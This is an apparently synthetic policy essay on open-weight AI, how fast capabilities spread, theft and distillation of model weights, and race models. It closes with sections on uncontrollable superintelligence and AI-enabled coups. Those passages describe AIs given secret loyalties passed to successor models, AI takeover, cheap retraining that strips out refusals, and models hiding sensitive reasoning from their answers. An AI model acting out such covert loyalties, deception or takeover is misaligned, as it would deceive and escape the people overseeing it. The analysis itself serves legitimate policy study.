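In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Anthropic found screening its users too complex and took both models offline. The episode strengthened the case for open weights, which no company or government can take back once people have copies. Arthur Mensch, the co-founder of Mistral, complained in a column that Europeans had no say in the shutdown or the return of access, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*.

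Mensch regards concentration as a main risk of AI. In an October interview reported in ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he warned that two or three companies could control a technology responsible for much of the world's economic growth. He was sceptical about a loss of control, arguing that AI is software and its operators can disconnect the machines it runs on. This argument fits poorly with his support for open weights, since Mistral can't disconnect a copy on somebody else's machine. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* points out that his company depends heavily on demand for European independence.

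Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a similar case in 2024, when he told a Chinese interviewer that keeping a model closed protects a company from competitors only temporarily. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, developers in Japan and Singapore have built important national models on the weights of Chinese models, and openness gives China influence over AI abroad.

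A country that downloads the weights of a Chinese model becomes less dependent on American companies, but it may still need China for the next version. It can't easily reproduce the model. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none gave the complete training data information that a strict definition of open source requires.

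In the United States, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. Google and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that a few closed models create single points of failure. Hugging Face's experience supports the companies' case. It used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after closed models hosted by other companies had blocked the work, according to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. However, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the big technology companies behind the letter have business interests in open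 models.

Attackers can also use open-weight models. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared. They would keep open models but want shared standards for deciding which ones are safe to release.

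Developers may stop releasing weights just when open weights are most important for preventing a monopoly. By November 2026 Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, and the Chinese government was considering export controls on the most advanced systems. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft controls could cover models that take 10²⁶ FLOP to train or have at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above that threshold. If governments close off models as they approach superintelligence, open weights could fail to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence even if they prevent one on ordinary AI.

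### If one holder could overwhelm every defence

Much of the case for adaptation depends on attackers being weak. It is far less convincing if one holder of superintelligence could overwhelm every defence. A terrorist with a good chatbot still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so society can try to stop the attack at each of those points. A hostile state already has the materials and equipment, and a superintelligence could supply the skill, as Nielsen fears. Patching software helps much less if the attacker's AI is far better than the defender's.

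The objections about freedom and monopoly still hold. Enforcing a ban would require intrusive monitoring, and a world that depended on one superintelligence would have a more dangerous single point of failure than a world that depended on one chatbot. Prevention therefore has drawbacks and risks, but that doesn't mean a society that gave up on it would survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a holder is unlikely to exist. They think the important factor is an AI's power to change its surroundings, which they expect people to keep limited. They also doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. For example, they predict it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their dismissal of superintelligence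 and their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about people who use AI, one group might have much better AI than another. They also leave out military AI, which a hostile government would be likely to use. They concede that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But a government can't undo an open release once people around the world have downloaded the weights.

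Buterin's reply is compatible with superintelligence being possible. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. He adds that even imperfect defences might deter an attack if they made it likely to partly fail. He thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so the technology should spread enough to maintain a balance of power.

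Kokotajlo argued in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that secure networks would not be enough. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to a huge robot army built in the United States and China. He also doubted that anyone would have a trustworthy AI almost as capable as the leader's. That doubt is weaker if several developers have solved alignment, but an obedient superintelligence could build the army as well as a misaligned one. Kokotajlo still agreed with Buterin that building up one dominant AI is not the only path, and he wants international coordination to govern AGI.

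Buterin's plan works only if capabilities spread before any holder can build such an army. Each new holder makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the rest, but also adds to the risk of a first strike, which worried Herd. A wider spread is safer only if the defences can stop even the least scrupulous holder.

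## How fast a capability reaches the next developer

Training a computer to label the photographs in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to show how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance can fall. The faster it falls, the sooner other developers can match the leader. A fast fall would shrink the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety and the buffer that Toner wants to use for defence. It would suit Buterin better, because he wants capabilities to spread before anyone gets too far ahead.

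### Two effects of cheaper training

Better chips provide more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms need less arithmetic to reach the same performance. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one formula. If a developer spends i dollars on training, it gets a performance of

p = A(H(i))

where H turns dollars into operations and A turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, so the same spending buys more.

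A fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. This is called the access effect. There is also a performance effect, which is that the same budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach abilities that nobody has had before. Suppose a model needs a certain level of performance to help a novice make a dangerous virus, and a large company, a small company and a hobbyist each keep their budgets the same. The large company reaches that level first, then the small one, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the large company has models far beyond that level, so a dangerous ability can spread widely while the leader stays ahead.

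The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99 per cent accurate by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and everyone else could catch up. Pathogen design might have a similar ceiling, since further skill would add little once a developer's system can design a virus contagious and lethal enough to cause a catastrophe.

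Some dangerous abilities may also take little computing power to develop from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop bioweapons. A policy that covers only the largest training runs would miss such tools.

The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leading developers spend more every year and keep many of their methods secret, while followers copy what they can.

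### How quickly the cost falls

Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the underlying finding that the required compute halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out gains from later stages, such as training models to reason step by step.

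Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the research organisation Epoch AI or at Google DeepMind, report a faster fall in their paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Long-term progress is hard to measure because good models soon get nearly perfect scores on most tests. To get around this, they fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Each model has a capability and each test has a difficulty, and a model scores 50 per cent on a test when the two are equal.

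They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Meta's Llama models come in families that share their algorithms and data, so differences within a family should come from compute. Across three families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.7). Frontier models improved by 0.297 units a year more than their compute could explain. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply its compute each year by

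e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range is 1 to 50, mainly because estimates from the three families differ. The newest family alone would give 20. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, because the compute for such a model's final training run doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. Their figure is therefore a better measure of research progress than of how fast a developer can catch up by copying.

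MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on a widely used index, its author used data from 2023 to 2025 to find the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far, and drew a line through these record-holders over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the lines the author trusted most fell about 60-fold. The method is noisy, with individual lines ranging from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

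Rohin Shah, who had worked with Ho on the other estimate, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He thought two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result, because their makers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without them and got a 44-fold average and the same 16-fold median. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models but still thought the method was unreliable. He added that newer models may do well partly because their makers train for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But he too expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year.

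Shah was right that the starting point matters, because an inefficient leader is much easier to match than an efficient one. In Epoch AI's table of models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores slightly higher than Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's estimated compute. It scores slightly lower than GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about one eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. Epoch labels the compute figures for both American models speculative.

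Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Its author thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

The time t that a capability takes to become a hundred times cheaper, at a yearly fall of r, is

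t = log(100) / log(r)

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP is the most that a developer could normally use, and nobody would have to report a run below 10²² FLOP. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the different rates give these times:

| Yearly fall in compute | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²² FLOP |
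|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If the compute needed to train a given capability fell 60-fold a year, the fastest rate, a treaty that limited training but not research would have to lower its limits a hundredfold in little more than a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. Training a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take such a chip one year once the requirement had fallen far enough, which would happen in about nine and a half years if it fell threefold a year, or two and a half years if it fell 60-fold a year.

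These projections may overstate what small computers will be able to do, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an experiment described in Epoch's newsletter, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Someone with a basement cluster might get little from an advance that makes a giant data centre far more productive.

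*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. The compute needed for modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, while advances at the frontier came mainly from using more compute. An ability can therefore come to need very little compute within a few years of its first appearance, even if the next one still needs a lot. For superintelligence, those years would be counted from when somebody first built one, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

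### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. In data through December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate from older data is three months.

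Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the seven-month average for China and the four-month average for open-weight models largely describe the same companies. The average for China is higher because it includes 2023 and 2024, when catching up took longer. Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek released R1, the first very capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though R1 didn't fully catch up.

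When no two models have the same score, there are several ways to convert scores into a lag in months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that an analyst can compare the follower with the next leading model above it, compare it with the one below it, or draw smooth lines through both groups. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier, so the lag was roughly five to eight months. Even that estimate is too precise, because the uncertainty range for K2.6 covers almost 11 points, or about nine months of progress at Epoch's estimate of the frontier's recent pace, 14 points a year.

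The four-month lag in open-weight models also corresponds to an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, the leaders would take about seven months to advance that far. The two figures differ because the lag measures how long ago the leaders first reached the follower's level, while the gap in points measures how far ahead they are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in a June 2026 snapshot that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on its index, and the best closed model already scored 60.

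Public tests probably make followers look better than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may instead arise because private testers sometimes use outside hosting companies that serve the open models badly. If the full correction is right, a four-month lag on public tests is really closer to eight months.

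This makes it harder to accept that China has already caught up. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A lead of a few per cent on a test can still represent months of work.

The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of them. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks should therefore pay more attention to the lag in cyber tasks than to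 the average lag across all abilities.

These figures cover only publicly known models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so during those four months its real lead was longer than release dates suggest. A developer of superintelligence might have strong reasons to keep it private for longer, or to announce nothing at all.

### Copying a model's answers

A follower can save much of the leader's compute through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which a follower doesn't have to supply.

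In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still copying American models. DeepSeek had earlier denied that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that its web data included text written by other companies' models. Critics replied that American companies had trained their own models on other people's work without asking, and they could point to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This is a reasonable complaint about double standards, but it doesn't affect how much distillation helps.

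The size of the benefit is unclear. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words in DeepSeek's pretraining data. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to teach smaller models to reason. A modest number of good examples can therefore help a follower that already has a strong model. They can't replace pretraining, and they are less useful for surpassing the model that produced them.

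The leader can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding its model's reasoning. It can also stop selling access to its best model, though it would lose revenue. Outsiders could not distil a superintelligence that its developer used only inside the company.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can skip the training. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes at half a byte to one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. The thief can go from months behind to having the same model in a day, so the estimates of algorithmic progress don't apply.

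Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and major terrorist groups to be the likely thieves. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building. They thought companies would need government help to resist the most capable states. Weights can also leak without espionage. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

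A stolen model is a copy of what the leader had on one day. The thief doesn't automatically get the training data, the code or the people who know how to build the next version. If the leader continues to improve, the thief must steal again or learn to make its own progress to keep up. That limits what a rival state gains, but a terrorist group may need only one model with one dangerous skill. Cheap extra training can remove the model's refusals.

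### Published research and departing staff

In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms. Four years later it disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4. Such secrecy can matter a great deal, because *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A follower that learned the best developer's methods could gain more from them than from several years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

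A successful product shows rivals that an approach works, even if its developer keeps the details secret. OpenAI hid o1-preview's full reasoning from users, but DeepSeek built a reasoning model within months and then published its method, which helped other developers. A leading developer that released nothing would not give its rivals this clue, although they might still guess from its purchases and behaviour that it had found something.

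Pilz and colleagues think that improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies. In December 2025, for example, the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. A researcher who moves may know which expensive experiments failed, which can save the new employer a lot of computing time even if the researcher takes no documents. Some employees do take documents, and in January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets about the company's chips and data-centre software.

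Employers can punish theft, but they can't make people forget what they know. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that very strict rules might also drive away researchers.

### What a follower still has to pay for

Although old capabilities become cheaper, the cost of staying at the frontier rises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, that spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become three times as efficient. The leaders' effective compute (the amount they would have needed with the old algorithms) therefore grows each year by

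1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

A developer with a flat budget gets the better chips and algorithms but not the extra spending, so its effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year. If it starts level with the leader, it falls about four and a half months further behind each year. The measured lags haven't grown like that, which suggests the followers have been spending more, finding better methods of their own or using the shortcuts.

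A follower that raises its spending as fast as the leader stays a fixed time behind. Suppose it has a tenth of the leader's compute, both increase their compute fourfold a year, and both get algorithms that become six times as efficient. Their effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, and the follower's lag is

log(10) / log(24) ≈ 0.72 years, or about nine months

This is close to the measured lags, though the match may be partly luck. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, the follower would be about 17 months behind. Cutting its compute tenfold would therefore add only about nine months to the lag, and smuggled chips would reduce that delay. Under these assumptions, export controls can gain useful time, but a leader that wants to stay several years ahead would need to hold back much more than chips.

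A newcomer also has to build a data centre. The record for building one is four months, but the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site is 12 months, according to Finke. During construction, a newcomer with excellent algorithms or a stolen model may have too few chips to use them well.

Running a large model takes many chips too. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 18 H100 chips just to hold its weights in memory at half a byte per parameter. That copy could serve many users at once, but a thief with only 18 chips could not do as much work with it as a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. The difference is larger for reasoning models, because they do better on hard problems when they have more computing time.

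The number of chips needed to run a model depends on its use. A group that wants advice on making one virus may need to run only a single copy, while a government that wants millions of AI workers to speed up its research needs an enormous number of chips. Stolen weights could therefore make a mass-casualty attack possible long before they let the thief compete with the leader in developing new technology.

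### When AI does the research

The measured lags come from a time when people still direct most AI research. With the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. The number of months might also change.

A recent speed-up offers some evidence that followers can keep pace when progress accelerates. When Ho and colleagues looked for a break in their data, they found that frontier capabilities had improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Followers did not fall further behind. DeepSeek released a rival to o1-preview within four months, while open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather see several developers stay close together than one hold a long lead. But reasoning was a fairly simple idea for outsiders to reproduce,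 and OpenAI was selling access to models that used it. A leader whose AIs made many small discoveries in private would be harder to follow.

How far such a leader could get depends on whether better software alone can sustain rapid progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether recursive self-improvement could keep accelerating without new chips. If it did, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly. Researchers describe the strength of this feedback loop with a number for how much software progress comes from extra research effort. The process speeds up if this number is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch's newsletter.

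The need for compute could slow the loop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research and some small experiments, which found that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme theoretical case. Let T be a developer's training compute and A the quality of its algorithms. Capability equals T × A while A is smaller than T, but cannot exceed T². A developer with ten units of compute would gain from raising A from 5 to 10, but not from raising it further to 50. If real AI behaves even partly like this, a leader couldn't keep pulling ahead of a rival with nearly as many chips for very long, but a rival with far fewer would fall behind.

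Governments might notice an acceleration too late to respond. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress after two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the tests with no acceleration. It uses published scores, so it would miss progress that a developer did not publish.

An automated researcher would also be worth more to a thief than any present model, because it could start work on its own successor, while a stolen chatbot soon becomes outdated. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would start with equally good AI researchers but about a tenth of the research effort. The thief would then fall behind unless its AIs made better use of their chips or it stole again.

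## Whether it matters whose superintelligence it is

How much a country should fear a rival's superintelligence depends first on whether anyone can control it. If nobody can, the rival's aims will have little influence on what it does, but if the rival can, those aims could decide how everyone else lives.

### If nobody can control it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take the first view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's website, they argue that it wouldn't help for the "good guys" to get there first, because an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from whoever happens to be closest to it. Present methods don't produce AIs that do what their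 operators intend, and a superintelligence would leave engineers no room for trial and error. They add that the Chernobyl operators neglected their safety manuals, but AI engineers have no such manual and are working with something less well understood than a reactor.

The conclusion follows if the premise is right, but a review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. A different answer to any of these could make the builder's values matter again. For example, a builder that survived an attempted takeover by its own AI would still be there to direct the next one.

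Even if nobody could control a superintelligence, it would still matter who is ahead, if only because some developers may be more willing to stop. A 2026 forum essay, *China won't win the AI race*, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party might be one of them, because a party obsessed with keeping power should see a data centre full of geniuses as an invasion. The essay notes that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted a ban on selling them, and that the Chinese government publicised court rulings protecting workers from replacement by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. However, officials in an authoritarian state may hide a fault to avoid blame, and anyone who warned the public would probably be punished.

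A simpler explanation for the evidence of Chinese caution is that China's government doesn't expect superintelligence soon, so it has no reason to hurry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Toner said she saw little sign that China's leaders were pursuing superintelligence the way the leading American companies were, though she thought DeepSeek was. If the government came to expect superintelligence soon, it might hurry a great deal.

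### A race between enemies

In the middle case, developers can control a superintelligence if they are careful enough, but being careful slows them down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this case. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team then receives one of these payoffs:

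| Outcome | Payoff to the team |
|---|---|
| It builds a successful AI | 1 |
| Another team builds a successful AI | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

At an enmity (e) of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

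s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise this is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the teams still have different aims, and each values the other's success only half as much as its own. Even so, both choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

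At high enmity, the teams gain nothing from the risks they take. Each has a half chance of winning and, if it wins, a half chance that its AI works, so its average payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, and the average payoff would have been 0.5. Neither team can achieve this alone, because a team that becomes more careful is more likely to lose.

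Extra teams make this worse. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of only 0.4, so their chance of disaster is 60 per cent, higher than for two teams that hate each other. Information can also make it worse. For two teams with µ = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
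| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes risks. Inspections that reveal teams' capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous. However, real inspectors could also check a rival's precautions, which the teams in the model cannot do, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

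When everyone's capability is public, the model also shows what a lead is worth. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can therefore be only as careful as

s = Δ / e

before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. With an advantage of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if the advantage doubles or if enmity halves.

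In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety", because countries in a close race would abandon caution. The formula also implies that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but this effect is offset if the follower's enmity, e, rises too. If export controls double both America's advantage and China's fear of an American success, America can be no more careful than before.

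The percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that they left out uncertain information, differences in enmity between pairs of teams, and the way a race unfolds gradually. They also excluded enmity above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. In the comments on *AI arms race*, a forum post about such races, readers suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety just to make an AI useful.

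The model has larger gaps. It gives every team the option of complete safety, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has. If the highest achievable safety level were 0.1, even the friendliest teams would cause a disaster nine times out of ten. The model also ends when the first team finishes, so it leaves out the possibility that someone steals the winner's AI or builds a second one. Toner doubts that there is a finish line, and without one a team that is a month behind has much less to fear.

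### How different the values are

Enmity depends on what each side believes about the other, so exaggerating a rival's wickedness makes the race more dangerous. But understating it could also be a mistake. Aschenbrenner warned that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control everyone at home. On this view enmity, e, is close to 1, and a democracy might reasonably accept a large risk of accident to avoid coming second.

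Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, saying that today's political disputes would lose much of their meaning if someone controlled a superintelligence. A dictator whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put opponents in camps. Voters wouldn't need to worry that a president would overregulate small businesses, because an AI would build whatever anyone wanted.

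A dictator with a superintelligence might still treat people badly. Some rulers persecute people out of hatred or a desire to be worshipped, and a superintelligence wouldn't remove those motives. Rulers now treat people decently partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler who needed none of them would give up almost nothing by being generous, but would also lose nothing by neglecting them.

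Values that look similar today may also diverge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that people with very different moral views agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. With much greater power, each group could pursue its ultimate aims, and a world designed for the most pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy people's preferences. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles. An American and a Chinese government could diverge in this way, and so could two Americans.

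Researchers have tested whether the models themselves differ in values. In September 2025 tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. *China won't win the AI race* cites an audit in which DeepSeek's internal reasoning often contained politically sensitive material that its answers left out or reworded. Much of this is deliberate, because Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

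American models have leanings too. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures and found that Western and Chinese models judged them differently, and that Western models also differed from one another.

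A model's leanings are poor evidence of what its owner would do with a superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats in government have both used models that lean left, and a left-leaning answer about taxes doesn't show whether a company's chief executive would share power. The leanings are also easy to change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. An army could similarly train a model without any of the public version's leanings. An intent-aligned superintelligence would take its aims from its operator.

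A government's censorship is better evidence of how it rules than of what it wants abroad, such as whether it would try to conquer other countries. When DeepSeek's model refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the refusal shows that Chinese authorities can make a private company hide an atrocity from its users. They could probably make a company's superintelligence do the same on a much larger scale. That is a good reason to fear what such a government would do to its own citizens.

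The race isn't neatly split between democracies and dictatorships either. Toner described a reported plan to send hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, a hereditary autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. OpenAI took part in one of the deals and presented it as a victory for democracy. A dissident there would see a partner of the American coalition as the developer with different values.

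### A small group in any country

Someone who trusts American institutions more than Chinese ones still has to ask whether the American ones would remain in charge. In "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy.

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the help of many people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a plotter may need very few human helpers.

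Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal to one person instead of the law. A company's leaders could give its AIs a secret loyalty, which the AIs might then build into the next generation of models and into military systems the government buys. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. The third danger grows with the group's advantage, so a policy that protects America's lead from China may put Americans at greater risk from such a group.

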